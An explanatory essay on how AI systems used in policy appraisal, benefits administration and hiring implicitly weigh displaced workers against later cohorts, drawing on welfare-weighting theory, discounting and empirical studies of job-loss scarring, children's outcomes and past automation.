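# Should AI systems that make economic decisions weigh displaced workers differently from their descendants?

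## The question and the terms it needs

Suppose a regional government has to decide whether to automate its port. Driverless cranes and trucks would replace 1,000 dockworkers, most of them middle-aged and few trained for other work. Shipping would get cheaper, firms that depend on it would move in, and thirty years later, young people starting work in the region would earn more than they otherwise would. An official asks an AI system to compare the costs with the benefits and recommend a decision. To do that, the system has to weigh the dockworkers' losses against the young people's gains, and any way of doing so gives the two groups some relative importance.

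Automation, plant closures and trade regularly produce cases like this, because the people who lose from economic change are often not the people who gain. Economists have methods for adding up such gains and losses, and philosophers have argued for more than a century about whether a later gain should count for less. Both the methods and the arguments are relevant when AI systems advise on policy, administer benefits or screen job applicants. Should these systems weigh displaced workers differently from their descendants? People who think so may have different reasons: that the descendants' gains come later, that the displaced workers are poorer, that somebody owes them compensation, or that they are too old to retrain. These reasons do not all justify the same adjustment, and some may justify none.

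### Displaced workers, weights and present values

A displaced worker is someone who loses an established job because the employer closes the plant, automates the work or lays off a large group, and not because of poor performance. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a similar definition. Its *Worker Displacement* (2026) covers employees aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because the plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished their position or shift. It counts 7.4 million such workers for 2023 to 2025, of whom 3.3 million had held the job for at least three years and so better fit the word "established". The survey leaves out the self-employed and has no category for automation, so its figures cannot show how many people were displaced by machines. A dockworker replaced by a crane would presumably report that the employer had abolished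 the position, as 44.4 percent of those with at least three years in the job did, but so would a manager who lost a post in a merger.

A weight is the number by which an analyst multiplies one person's gain or loss before adding it to other people's. Analysts use weights in a social welfare function, a rule that turns everyone's gains and losses into one ranking of the options. In *Benefit–Cost Analysis and Distributional Weights*, the legal scholar Matthew Adler (2016) imagines three people, Jim, Sue and Laura, whose wellbeing is 10, 30 and 40 under one policy and 11, 25 and 40 under another. A utilitarian function adds the numbers, so the first policy wins by 80 to 76. The second wins only if Jim's one-unit gain outweighs Sue's five-unit loss, which requires a weight on Jim more than five times the weight on Sue.

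Some functions do give Jim extra weight. A prioritarian function gives more weight to changes in the wellbeing of people who are worse off, by an amount that depends on the formula. Adding the square roots of the three numbers still ranks the first policy higher, but adding their negative reciprocals (−1/10, −1/30 and so on), which gives much more priority to the worse off, ranks the second higher. No further fact about Jim and Sue settles which formula is right. Adler's *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy* (2024) treats the choice as an ethical one and assigns the authority to make it to officials or institutions such as an elected president or a legislature.

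Most appraisals add up money rather than wellbeing, because prices are easy to find and wellbeing is hard to measure. In *Discounting the Future*, the philosopher John Broome (1994) explains when this works. He supposes that labour costs $10 an hour and wine $5 a bottle, so that at the margin everyone values an hour of leisure and two bottles equally. A project that yields more than two bottles an hour is plainly good if the people who do the work also get the wine. If the project instead forces some people to work unpaid and gives the wine to others, it still makes a profit at the same prices, but the profit no longer shows that the project is a good idea. Prices show how each person values wine against their own leisure, but not how one person's wine compares with another person's leisure. The port is closer to this second case.

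Date adds a further complication. The present value of a future sum is what it is worth today at a given discount rate, the yearly percentage by which an analyst reduces the value of later money. For a sum due in *t* years at a rate *r*, the formula is:

present value = future sum ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance for British government analysts, sets a standard discount rate of 3.5 percent for the first 30 years, at which £1,000 due in ten years is worth about £709 now. In their independent advice to the Treasury, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), Freeman and Groom write that the rate is meant to assign a weight to later costs and benefits. A present value therefore already includes such a weight. They recommend that projects spanning generations also report their undiscounted effects over time, so that people can argue about fairness separately.

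With invented numbers, the port plan costs 1,000 displaced dockworkers $100,000 each in present value, or $100 million today. In 30 years it gives 10,000 new workers $30,000 each, or $300 million then. Both sums are assumed to be certain and free of inflation. The $300 million has to be converted to a present value before the $100 million can be subtracted from it. Each dockworker loses more than three times what each new worker gains, and there are ten new workers for every dockworker. The figures do not show how rich either group is, whether anyone compensates the dockworkers, or who the new workers are.

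### Three groups that people call descendants

In the port example, "descendants" cannot simply mean the dockworkers' own children. A thousand dockworkers are unlikely to have more than two or three thousand children between them, too few to match the group that gains. The gains also go to new workers, and a child who is ten today will be forty when they arrive. If the workers' own children do gain, for instance because a new employer opens within a few years, the question becomes partly a family matter. Many parents would accept a loss for a child's sake, and income moves between parents and children in both directions. A parent's lost wage may therefore fall on the child too, which leaves little to trade off between them. A dockworker's willingness to give something up for her daughter is also no evidence of what a childless colleague would accept for strangers.

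The 10,000 are better described as a later cohort, meaning people who enter the labour market after the jobs have gone, whether or not they are related to anyone who lost one. Their gains do not reach the dockworkers through a shared household, so any compensation has to come from a government, an employer or some other institution. People who will start work five years after the port automates are in school now, while someone who starts at 20 in thirty years' time will not be born for another ten years. Campos (2018), in *Intergenerational Justice Today*, separates justice between the young and the old, which general theories of justice can handle, from justice between present people and past or future ones, which those theories were not built for. The port case does not fit neatly into either category, because some of the newcomers are not yet born but their lives may well overlap with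 that of a dockworker who is 45 today.

"Descendants" can also mean future people in general. The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) defines future generations as those "that do not yet exist", who will inherit the planet. This excludes children alive today, as the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Duties to the future through an intergenerational equity lens* (2024) states explicitly. The same document acknowledges a looser usage, in which people commonly describe duties to the future as duties to "our children and grandchildren", born or unborn.

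This widest meaning covers a number of future people that the Chief Executives Board calls "possibly infinite". If the port's benefits reached all of them and each counted equally, the dockworkers' $100 million would be a negligible part of the total, and the answer would depend almost entirely on a forecast of how long the benefits last. An AI system asked to consider "future generations" could reach the opposite recommendation from one asked to consider "the next generation of workers", even if both used the same data and agreed about the dockworkers.

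People who do not yet exist raise another difficulty, which philosophers call the non-identity problem. Which people are born depends on who meets whom and when, and large policies change that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* cites a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million babies, most of whom would very likely not exist otherwise. Closing a port to human labour also moves families around. The dockworkers can compare their wages with what they would have earned had the port stayed as it was, but a woman born inland because her parents left the docks cannot, since she would never have been born in that case.

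How much that matters is in dispute. On a strict view, an act harms or benefits people only if it makes those same people worse or better off than they would have been, so the dockworkers have a kind of complaint that some of the newcomers' gains cannot offset. On an impersonal view, it is enough that the people alive in thirty years are better off than those who would have been alive instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, many theorists think a plausible ethics of future generations must be at least partly impersonal. The difficulty does not arise for the dockworkers' children or a cohort already in school, which is a good reason to ask which descendants someone means before arguing about how much weight to give them.

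### Three things "weigh differently" can mean

The most controversial meaning is a different weight per unit of wellbeing, so that the same improvement counts for more in one life than in another. An analyst might count a year free of hardship as 1 for a dockworker and 0.8 for a newcomer, only because the newcomer's year comes later. Economists call this pure time preference. Broome reports that most philosophers oppose it and that, as far as he can tell, more economists reject it than approve. A prioritarian function also weights wellbeing unequally, but its weights depend on how badly off people are, regardless of when they live.

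A different weight per dollar is a much more modest proposal. It can follow from counting everyone's wellbeing equally, since an extra $1,000 usually does more for a poor household than for a rich one. Counting a dockworker's dollar double can therefore be consistent with treating people as equals, because the extra weight applies to the dollar and not to the person. For the same reason, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's main guidance on appraising proposals, lets analysts weight money by the income of the group that receives or loses it, provided they also show the unweighted figures. Broome similarly argues that one can consistently discount later goods without discounting later wellbeing.

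A decision-maker can also treat people differently while weighing them equally in both senses. If the regional government pays a 58-year-old crane operator an income until his pension starts and offers a 19-year-old an apprenticeship, it is responding to their different needs without ranking one above the other. Equal weights can produce results that look harsh. If there is one training place, and the 19-year-old would use the skill for forty years and the crane operator for seven, a rule that counts a year of better pay the same for both will probably give her the place.

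Outsiders can see how a system treats each group but have to guess at the weights behind that treatment. If an agency spends $8,000 on each displaced worker and $2,000 on each school-leaver, it may care more about displaced workers, believe they are poorer, or have found that helping them costs more. An implied weight is the weight that would explain a system's decisions, whether or not anyone chose it. Calculating one requires an assumption about what each dollar achieves.

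### Where AI systems make the tradeoff

In policy advice, the weights usually come from choices that look technical. A language model that drafts a comparison for the port has to pick a time horizon, a discount rate and a list of affected groups. Stopping the analysis after ten years leaves out the 10,000 newcomers, and reporting only a single net figure hides what happens to the dockworkers. The model recommends and the official decides. HM Treasury treats appraisal by people the same way, describing it as advice to decision makers and warning that a ranking by cost and benefit is not sufficient on its own. An official in a hurry may still adopt the draft's total, including weights that nobody discussed.

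In benefits administration, an employment service has a limited number of counsellors and training places, and software can score each new claimant, for example by their chance of long-term unemployment. A displaced worker of 55 and a school-leaver may compete for the same training place, so the "later cohort" here is already alive and seeking help at the same time. Depending on the rules, a caseworker may be able to overrule the score, or the score may determine what help the claimant gets.

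An employer that uses software to rank applicants wants good hires and has no social welfare function in mind. But if the software marks people down for two years out of work, it favours recent graduates over displaced workers, just as an explicit weight would. If 2,000 people apply and the recruiter reads only the top 50 applications, the software has in practice rejected the other 1,950, even though the recruiter formally makes the choice. No discount rate is involved, because both groups want the same jobs now.

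## What displaced workers lose

The port example used an assumed loss of $100,000 per dockworker. A real appraisal needs an estimate, and comparing a worker's pay before and after displacement gives the wrong answer, because pay would have changed anyway. Suppose a dockworker earned $60,000 before the port automated and earns $54,000 five years later, while similar workers at ports that kept their staff went from $60,000 to $66,000. The dockworker is losing $12,000 a year, twice the $6,000 drop in pay.

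Economists compare people who lost jobs in a closure or mass layoff with similar people who did not, following both groups for several years before and after the event. They call this an event study. If the gap between the two groups persists, they call it scarring, a lasting loss of earnings, health or employment caused by losing a job.

### How the comparison works

The standard version comes from Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan's *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993). Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, apply it to Washington State. Leaving out their adjustments for age, industry and the like, the equation is:

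earnings of worker *i* in quarter *t* = *a*ᵢ + *g*ₜ + *L*ₖ + error

Here *a*ᵢ is the worker's own usual level of earnings and *g*ₜ is whatever happened to everyone's earnings in that quarter. *L*ₖ is the extra gap for displaced workers *k* quarters before or after they lost the job, and it is zero for the comparison group. Lachowska and colleagues estimate it from 20 quarters before the job loss to 20 quarters after. The early values serve as a check, because if the two groups' earnings were already diverging years before the layoff, the later gap is hard to attribute to it. Some divergence just before the layoff is normal, since earnings tend to fall while a firm is in trouble, so careful studies take their baseline from earlier years.

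Closures give a clearer measure of how losing a job affects pay than partial layoffs do. An employer that dismisses a third of its staff may keep its better workers, in which case the low pay of the others afterwards partly reflects differences that existed before the layoff. Because a closure dismisses everyone, *Adjusters and Casualties* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) uses only closures in its study of West Germany. It counts a firm as closed only if fewer than 30 percent of its workers moved together to the same new establishment, because otherwise the firm may just have changed its registration number.

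Some bias remains. Workers with good prospects may leave a failing firm early, so Hanushek and colleagues include everyone who left in the two years before the closure. The comparison group is a harder problem. In their main analysis, Lachowska and colleagues compare displaced workers with people who stayed at the same employer for seven more years, which nobody could have known in advance. Without the layoff, some of the displaced workers would have quit, fallen ill or lost the job later anyway, so the comparison probably overstates their loss. The researchers reduce this problem by using only comparison workers who had claimed unemployment benefits at some point, usually during a short temporary layoff. They also drop displaced workers who go a full calendar year without earnings in the state. This excludes people who gave up looking for work, and probably makes the average loss look smaller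 than it was.

### Earnings, hourly pay and health

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan studied Pennsylvania workers who had spent at least six years with their employer when they lost their jobs in the early and mid-1980s. In the long run, these workers lost an average of 25 percent of their yearly earnings. Three-quarters of them came from manufacturing, which was shrinking there, so losses elsewhere may be smaller. *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) puts the losses found in later studies at 15 to 25 percent.

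Workers lose much more when they are laid off during periods of high unemployment. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) used U.S. Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to estimate men's losses over the 20 years after a mass layoff. Men lost an average of 1.4 years of their previous earnings if they were laid off when national unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. According to NBER's summary of the research, *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss*, the sample covers men under 50 with at least three years in the job, so it provides little evidence about older workers.

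If a dockworker earns $70,000 a year, the assumed loss of $100,000 is close to Davis and von Wachter's estimate for good times. In a deep recession, the same automation plan would cost each worker about $196,000, even though the cranes and the young people's later gains would be the same. An appraisal that uses a single figure from the literature would leave out this difference.

These totals are present values, so they depend on the discount rate. Davis and von Wachter use 5 percent a year, at which a dollar lost in year 20 counts as 38 cents. The present value of a constant annual loss over 20 years would be about 14 percent larger at 3.5 percent, the rate British government analysts use. Because scarring lasts so long, discounting shrinks the displaced workers' losses too, although it is usually discussed for its effect on the gains of later cohorts.

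Lachowska and colleagues could look further into the causes, because Washington State requires employers to report hours as well as pay. They followed 2,690 workers who had at least six years with one employer and lost the job in 2008 to 2010, during the Great Recession and its aftermath. Five years later these workers earned 16 percent less than the comparison group. (If a loss of that size lasted 20 years, its present value at 5 percent would be about two years' earnings, between Davis and von Wachter's two figures.)

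In the first year, almost all the lost earnings came from working fewer hours. After five years, fewer hours accounted for about 30 percent of the loss and lower hourly pay for about 70 percent. The exact split is uncertain, since it was 45 to 55 in Lachowska and colleagues' June 2018 draft. In both versions, most people who stayed in the labour force found work again, but at lower hourly pay. An employment service that closes a case once the claimant has a job would therefore record a success before most of the long-run loss had occurred.

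Lachowska and colleagues attribute 57 percent of the fall in these workers' hourly pay to the loss of a good match between worker and employer. Moves to lower-paying employers explain only 17 percent, and 70 percent of the workers moved to firms that generally paid at least as well as their old ones. The remaining 26 percent of the fall covers lost seniority and any stigma that future employers attach to a layoff. So a dockworker who knows one port's equipment, routines and people can lose a lot even if a well-paying employer next door is hiring.

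Losing a job can also shorten a life. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) linked the employment records of Pennsylvania workers to death records. Among men with long service, the death rate in the year after displacement was 50 to 100 percent higher than otherwise expected. The effect shrank quickly, but 20 years later the yearly risk of death was still 10 to 15 percent higher. If the increase lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. Much of that estimate depends on the smaller increase lasting into old age, because few men die in their forties and even doubling their risk for a year adds few deaths. The port's $100 million does not include these losses. Other researchers have found effects on happiness, household spending and the workers' children.

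### A minority has most of the losses

These figures are averages, and few displaced workers have the average experience. To see how losses vary between individuals, Hanushek and colleagues studied 15,500 workers aged 21 to 55 who left closing firms in West Germany between 2000 and 2005. They matched each worker with 20 people of the same gender, education, industry and occupation whose firms stayed open, choosing those with the most similar past earnings. They then combined these people's earnings into a "synthetic control" that tracked the displaced worker's earnings before the closure as closely as possible. The estimated loss is the difference between the synthetic control and the worker's actual earnings after the closure.

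Over five years, the average worker lost 1.26 years of earnings, but the most common loss was only 0.28 years, or about three months' pay. Nearly a quarter of the workers (3,631 people) earned more than their stand-ins. The quarter with the largest losses, whom the researchers call casualties, lost 3.57 years of earnings out of five. Their losses equal about 70 percent of the whole group's net loss.

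One heating and air-conditioning firm that closed in 2000 had 30 workers who met the study's criteria, 29 of whom had completed an apprenticeship. In the third year after the closure, their average loss reached about €18,000, or 38 percent of their old earnings. Roughly a third had suffered an immediate, sharp drop, and some of those never recovered. Many others continued to earn about as much as the workers they were compared with.

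Average losses differ between groups in the expected directions, but the groups overlap so much that these differences are a poor guide to how much an individual will lose. Workers without a vocational qualification lost an average of 1.9 years of earnings, compared with 0.8 for graduates. Workers over 45 lost 1.5 years and those under 30 lost 1.1, while women lost 1.6 and men 1.1. Even among women, 22 percent lost less than a month's pay over the five years. Education, age, gender, citizenship, region, occupation and the identity of the closing firm together explain 17 percent of the variation in losses. Most of that comes from the firm, which doesn't help predict losses on the day it closes because nobody yet knows its workers' average loss. Age, gender, education and citizenship account for less than 3 percent.

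One objection is that estimates for single workers are noisy, and no trait can predict noise. Hanushek and colleagues accept that they cannot reliably measure any one person's loss and defend only the overall pattern. They ran the same procedure on workers whose firms had not closed, as if the firms had, and the estimates clustered narrowly around zero. The large losses lie far outside that range but the gains do not, so some workers who seem to have gained may have been on track to do better anyway.

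The records also omit the self-employed and civil servants. The researchers count anyone who moved into such work as earning nothing, so some of the people they count as harmed must be living comfortably. This cannot explain most cases, because by the fifth year about two-thirds of those counted as harmed were back in recorded jobs and earning at least 10 percent less a day than the workers they were compared with.

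Over 60 percent of the workers who recovered changed industry straight away, compared with 30 percent of the casualties, who changed jobs about as often overall but later and with less success. Hanushek and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared 855 pairs of workers matched by firm, occupation, gender and age group. Few workers in either group gained a higher qualification. The researchers mention small differences in ability, family circumstances and luck as possible reasons for the contrast. They do not claim that moving quickly caused the recovery, and a worker with a sick parent or no savings may have been unable to move quickly.

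### What goes wrong with an average

Suppose an AI system appraising the port assigns each of the 1,000 dockworkers the average loss. If it only adds up dollars, the skew doesn't matter, because 1,000 times the average is the correct total. But if the system also takes into account that a dollar matters more to people who have less, using the average causes a problem, because it hides the people to whom a dollar matters most.

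The German figures allow a rough calculation if we assume that each worker would otherwise have received five full years' earnings, and ignore benefits and savings.

| Workers | Average change, in years of earnings | Left over, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter with the largest losses | −3.57 | 1.43 |
| Middle half | −1.04 | 3.96 |
| Quarter with the smallest losses or gains | +0.62 | 5.62 |
| Everyone, at the average | −1.26 | 3.74 |

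If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, the loss of wellbeing across the three groups is about 38 percent larger than if everyone had lost the average amount. Unemployment benefits would narrow the difference. But the calculation treats everyone within a group as losing the same amount, which hides the worst cases.

Relying on averages does more harm when a system decides what each person gets. Paying every worker 1.26 years' earnings would leave the hardest-hit quarter 2.3 years' earnings short and give the same amount to people who had come out ahead. For the same reason, Hanushek and colleagues warn that assistance based only on the characteristics of workers or firms may miss those who need it most.

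Better software can only partly predict which workers will lose the most. Hanushek and colleagues also tried a causal forest, a machine-learning method that sorts people into groups by combinations of traits and estimates the loss in each group. The tenth of workers with the worst forecasts lost 47 percent of their earnings in the first year, and the tenth with the best forecasts lost 11 percent. But when the researchers ranked the same people by their estimated actual losses, the worst-hit tenth had lost 83 percent and the tenth that fared best had gained 18 percent. Part of this gap was bound to appear, because a ranking by results always shows a wider spread than a ranking by forecasts. The forest also used fewer traits than earlier studies in Austria and Sweden, and a system with richer data might do better.

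Workers' experience in the year after a closure reveals more about who the casualties will be than their traits do. In that year, 35 percent of the casualties had no job at all, compared with 1 percent of the quarter of workers who did best. Part of this gap follows from the definition, since a year without pay helps make someone a casualty. Still, an agency that reviews its cases after a year can learn much that it could not have predicted when the plant closed.

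### Workers displaced from AI-exposed jobs

The German closures are more than 20 years old, and the most recent American evidence is much more limited. It comes from the Displaced Worker Supplement, questions that the government adds to its monthly household survey every two years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) covers people who lost jobs from 2023 to 2025. Among those who had held the job for at least three years, 66.1 percent had work again in January 2026, 18.3 percent were unemployed and the rest had left the labour force. The share back at work had barely changed since the previous survey.

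Of the people who lost a full-time job and found another, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent in the previous survey. Even the lower figure overstates how well displaced workers recovered, because it leaves out everyone who was still without work or had found only part-time work. It also compares new pay with old pay, so people who missed two years of raises can count as having lost nothing.

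Older workers were much less likely to be working again. The re-employment rate was 72.9 percent at ages 25 to 54, 57.3 percent at 55 to 64 and 38.6 percent at 65 and over. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a fuller breakdown for the January 2024 survey, in which about 16 percent of displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were unemployed, nearly the same share as among those aged 25 to 54. The re-employment gap between the two groups arose because 29 percent of the older group had left the labour force, against 9 percent of the younger one. Some of these people had presumably retired by choice, but the figures do not separate them from people who had given up looking for work.

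None of these numbers is specific to AI. Pierfrancesco Mei, an economist at Goldman Sachs, looked for an AI effect in the same survey, using data on more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. Lichtenberg (2026) reported the results in October in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. People who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The delay in returning to full-time work was about five weeks for people aged 35 and over and about three weeks for younger people, who also held fewer temporary jobs before then.

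These figures measure harm beyond what displaced workers ordinarily suffer, because the comparison group had also lost jobs. A month's delay would therefore add to the loss of 1.4 years' earnings. The evidence that AI is responsible is indirect, since an AI-exposed job is one whose tasks AI could plausibly do, and people lose such jobs for other reasons too. The one-year figure also calls for caution, because hardly anyone who lost a job in 2025 had been out of work for a full year when the survey took place in January 2026.

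Mei describes the longer searches and the extra unemployment as "comparable in magnitude" to the effects of earlier waves of technological change. In April 2026, Goldman's economists had published a study of occupations that technology has eroded since 1980. The study followed individual workers through long-running government surveys, according to KTVZ, an Oregon television station. Those workers also needed about a month longer to find a new job. Over ten years, according to Lichtenberg, young, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as other workers displaced by technology. People with less time in the old job also did better, which Mei attributes to more transferable skills. The AI data are still too limited to test for differences by education or place.

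The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College's *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?* similarly finds that older workers in jobs more exposed to AI have become somewhat more likely to leave work or become unemployed since ChatGPT launched in late 2022. But all this evidence covers people who already had jobs, so it leaves out the losses of young people whom employers never hired.

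## Whether their children and later workers gain

The port plan is based on the assumption that dockworkers lose and younger people gain. There is good evidence for the loss, but the gain is a forecast, and how plausible it is depends on which younger people the appraisal covers. A dockworker's son grows up in a household that has lost income, unlike a stranger who starts work thirty years later. Someone who leaves school the year after the cranes arrive may find that the port has stopped hiring.

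### The workers' own children

Parents in insecure jobs may differ from other parents in ways that affect their children, so studies of the children also rely mainly on firm closures and compare families that had the same income beforehand. Oreopoulos, Page and Stevens made this comparison using Canadian tax records in *The Intergenerational Effects of Worker Displacement* (2005). They studied children who were 12 to 14 in 1982 and whose fathers had worked for the same firm since at least 1978. For 1,718 of these children, the father's firm closed in 1982. About 58,000 others had fathers who stayed with their firm that year. Both groups of fathers earned about $43,000 on average in 1978. Ten years later the displaced fathers still earned about $43,000, and the others about $49,000.

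In the late 1990s, when the children were in their late twenties, those whose fathers had lost their jobs earned about 9 percent less than the comparison group, though the data are consistent with any loss between about 1 and 15 percent. They were also more likely to have received social assistance (13 percent against 10 percent). Oreopoulos and colleagues (2008) report the same 9 percent in the journal version, which follows more than 39,000 father-son pairs.

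Nearly all of the effect was in poor families. Children whose fathers' earnings had been in the lowest quarter earned 17 percent less, but Oreopoulos and colleagues found no effect in the top half. Lost income seems to have been the main reason. Most of the gap disappeared when the researchers also accounted for the fathers' incomes after the closure, while accounting for divorce or moving house made no difference.

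They also looked at fathers who lost their jobs in 1989, when the same generation of children was 19 to 21. These fathers' initial losses were nearly twice as large, yet their children earned as much as their peers. If displaced fathers had passed on some disadvantage unrelated to the job loss, these children should have earned less too.

Suppose a dockworker's daughter is 13 when the port automates and would otherwise earn $50,000 a year as an adult. A 9 percent loss would cost her $4,500 a year, which in less than seven years would cancel the $30,000 that the plan promises each new worker. But a father who earns $70,000 is probably not in the poorest quarter. If he isn't, the Canadian results suggest that she would lose little or nothing.

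Oreopoulos and colleagues compared children within the same economy, and in some versions within the same district and industry. If automation raises pay across a whole region, their comparison misses that benefit because both groups receive it. The 9 percent is therefore how far these children fell behind their peers. They may still have been better off than they would have been in a region that never modernised.

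### Why the results differ between countries

A similar study in Norway found that fathers' job losses had no significant effect on their children's later earnings. Bratberg, Nilsen and Vaage (2007), in *Job losses and child outcomes*, followed 58,853 pairs of fathers and children. The displaced fathers lost their jobs in 1986 or 1987, when the children were about 12 to 16, because their plant closed or cut at least 30 percent of its staff. The researchers measured the children's earnings from 1999 to 2001, when they were 25 to 30.

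Bratberg and colleagues favour the explanation that the Scandinavian welfare state makes children's prospects depend less on their parents' money. Unemployment benefits alone can't explain the difference, because fathers' incomes, including those benefits, were about 15 percent lower than expected in both countries four or five years after a closure. If policy protected the Norwegian children, it presumably did so in other ways, such as making education affordable for families that had lost income. The two results may also be closer than they look, since a small loss would fit the Canadian estimate and could easily go undetected in Norway.

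In the American evidence, the estimated effect of parental job loss on children's later incomes depends heavily on how job loss is defined. *Parental Income Shocks and Outcomes of Disadvantaged Youth in the United States* (Page, Stevens and Lindo, 2009) used a long-running household survey and found a large effect when it counted both layoffs and closures, but no average effect when it counted only closures. Before any adjustment for family background, the adult children of people who had lost jobs in closures earned slightly more than the comparison group, about $33,200 against $31,100.

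Page and colleagues suspect that workers whom employers choose to lay off differ from those they keep in ways that also affect their children. A firm that adopts AI usually keeps some of its staff, so it also has to choose whom to lay off, and a simple comparison of families afterward could overstate the harm to children. In Canada, however, adding mass layoffs to the analysis hardly changed the result.

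Only 242 of the children in the American sample had a parent whose employer closed, too few for precise estimates. Even so, Page and colleagues found signs of lasting harm to disadvantaged children, and larger effects on those who were young when the parent lost the job. The harm to disadvantaged children is consistent with the Canadian finding that most of the harm falls on poor families. Studies from different countries may therefore disagree partly because they average over families with very different resources.

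Family background can also matter when the children lose a job. In *The Impact of an Early Career Shock on Intergenerational Mobility*, Kaila, Nix and Riukula studied Finns aged 25 to 35 whose workplaces closed. Those with parents in the poorest fifth lost 154 percent more in earnings, measured in present value, than those with parents in the richest fifth. The gap was still large among people who had worked in the same plant. One reason is that children of high earners were more likely to work at their father's firm after losing a job.

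Kaila and colleagues' results make it harder to assume that a Nordic welfare state removes the influence of family background, though the study did not measure the effect of a parent's job loss. The results also suggest that displacement can harm a worker's children in a way that studies of childhood could miss, since a displaced dockworker can no longer recommend his son for a job at the port.

### What happened after telephone exchanges were automated

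The best historical case for how automation affects later workers is the telephone operator. Before dial telephones, operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard, and by 1920 this was one of the most common jobs for American women. Over the next two decades, exchanges serving more than half of the American telephone network switched to machines. Smaller cities usually switched all at once.

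*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares similar cities that switched to dial telephones at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in 1939. A large population was the main reason a city switched early, and the study adjusts for it. The paper separately analyzes women who were already operators and young women who came later.

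For the existing operators, they linked women in the 1920 and 1930 censuses to their records ten years later. This is hard to do because many women changed their surname when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that people had compiled on a genealogy website. They matched each operator with working women of similar age, race and family situation in the same neighbourhood, and calculated:

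effect = (operators − similar women, in cities that automated) − (operators − similar women, in cities that did not)

The second bracket removes any difference between operators and their neighbours that would have existed anyway. Ten years on, the switch had made operators who had been over 25 about 7 percentage points less likely to be working. That is a large effect, since only 57 percent of all the women in this age group's sample still had a job by then. The effect on younger operators' employment was smaller and less certain. Operators of all ages who still worked were more likely to have changed careers, and their occupations typically paid about 5 percent less than the ones they would otherwise have had.

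The second analysis compared successive generations of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group from which telephone companies mostly recruited. It covered 2,845 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had automated by 1940. In the cities that automated, the number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 percent almost immediately and never recovered. Because women often held the job for only a few years, the change may have closed off a first job to as many as 10 to 15 percent of the largest cohorts. Yet the share of young women in work barely changed, rising by an estimated 0.03 percentage points from a base of about 40 percent.

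That estimate has a margin of error of about 0.8 points, while the lost operator jobs amounted to only 0.66 points. So the data fit best with other work replacing all the lost jobs, but they do not quite rule out the possibility that nothing replaced them. Replacement is more convincing because Feigenbaum and Gross also find that more young women became secretaries, typists and restaurant workers. Most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before, such as doctors' offices that began to hire medical stenographers.

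None of this shows a gain for the later cohort. On average, the young women's occupations paid about 1 percent less after the switch, and about 2 percent less for those aged 16 to 20. Direct evidence on wages is weak because the census first recorded them in 1940, and Feigenbaum and Gross can't rule out a rise or fall of 10 percent. A gain of $30,000 over a thirty-year career is $1,000 a year, or 2 percent of a $50,000 salary. These data are too imprecise to detect a gain of the size the port plan promises, or an equal loss.

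The port might bring larger later gains than the telephone exchanges did, because its gains come from cheaper shipping. Telephone companies often raised their charges after automating, and Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that dialling saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone. But a comparison between cities would not show any benefits that reached every city, such as a network that could keep growing.

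The recovery also depended on conditions that people planning automation cannot guarantee. In the cities that suffered most at the start of the Great Depression, employment fell after the switch. Displacement seems to have been worse in manufacturing towns, where employers mostly hired men. Young white women could get office jobs that employers denied to many other women, and office work was growing anyway. The machines replaced only one occupation. If AI takes over entry-level tasks in many occupations at once, new workers will have fewer other jobs to turn to.

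### Young workers in AI-exposed jobs

The first people to lose from AI may be those just starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Their August 2026 revision covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of the tasks a language model could do or help with, and compared employment across the groups since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

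Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

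Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only about 2 percent, not 19 percent, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline. That resembles what happened to the young women who might have become telephone operators, although here the offset is incomplete and employment in every older age group grew over the same period.

Existing workers, however, have fared very differently from the operators. Young people in the most exposed jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before, but firms hired fewer young people into those jobs. Those who lose out this way never had the job, so surveys of displacement and employers' layoff counts do not include them.

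The pattern partly fits an effect of AI. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and not where they mainly use it to help with their own work. Excluding technology firms or adjusting for interest rates made little difference. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and there is good reason for caution. In their main regression, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts that to 9 points.

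The meaning of the smaller figure is disputed. The adjustment is appropriate if it removes the effect of something other than AI that has damaged graduates' prospects, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI does most harm in graduate jobs because it is good at what people learn from textbooks, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

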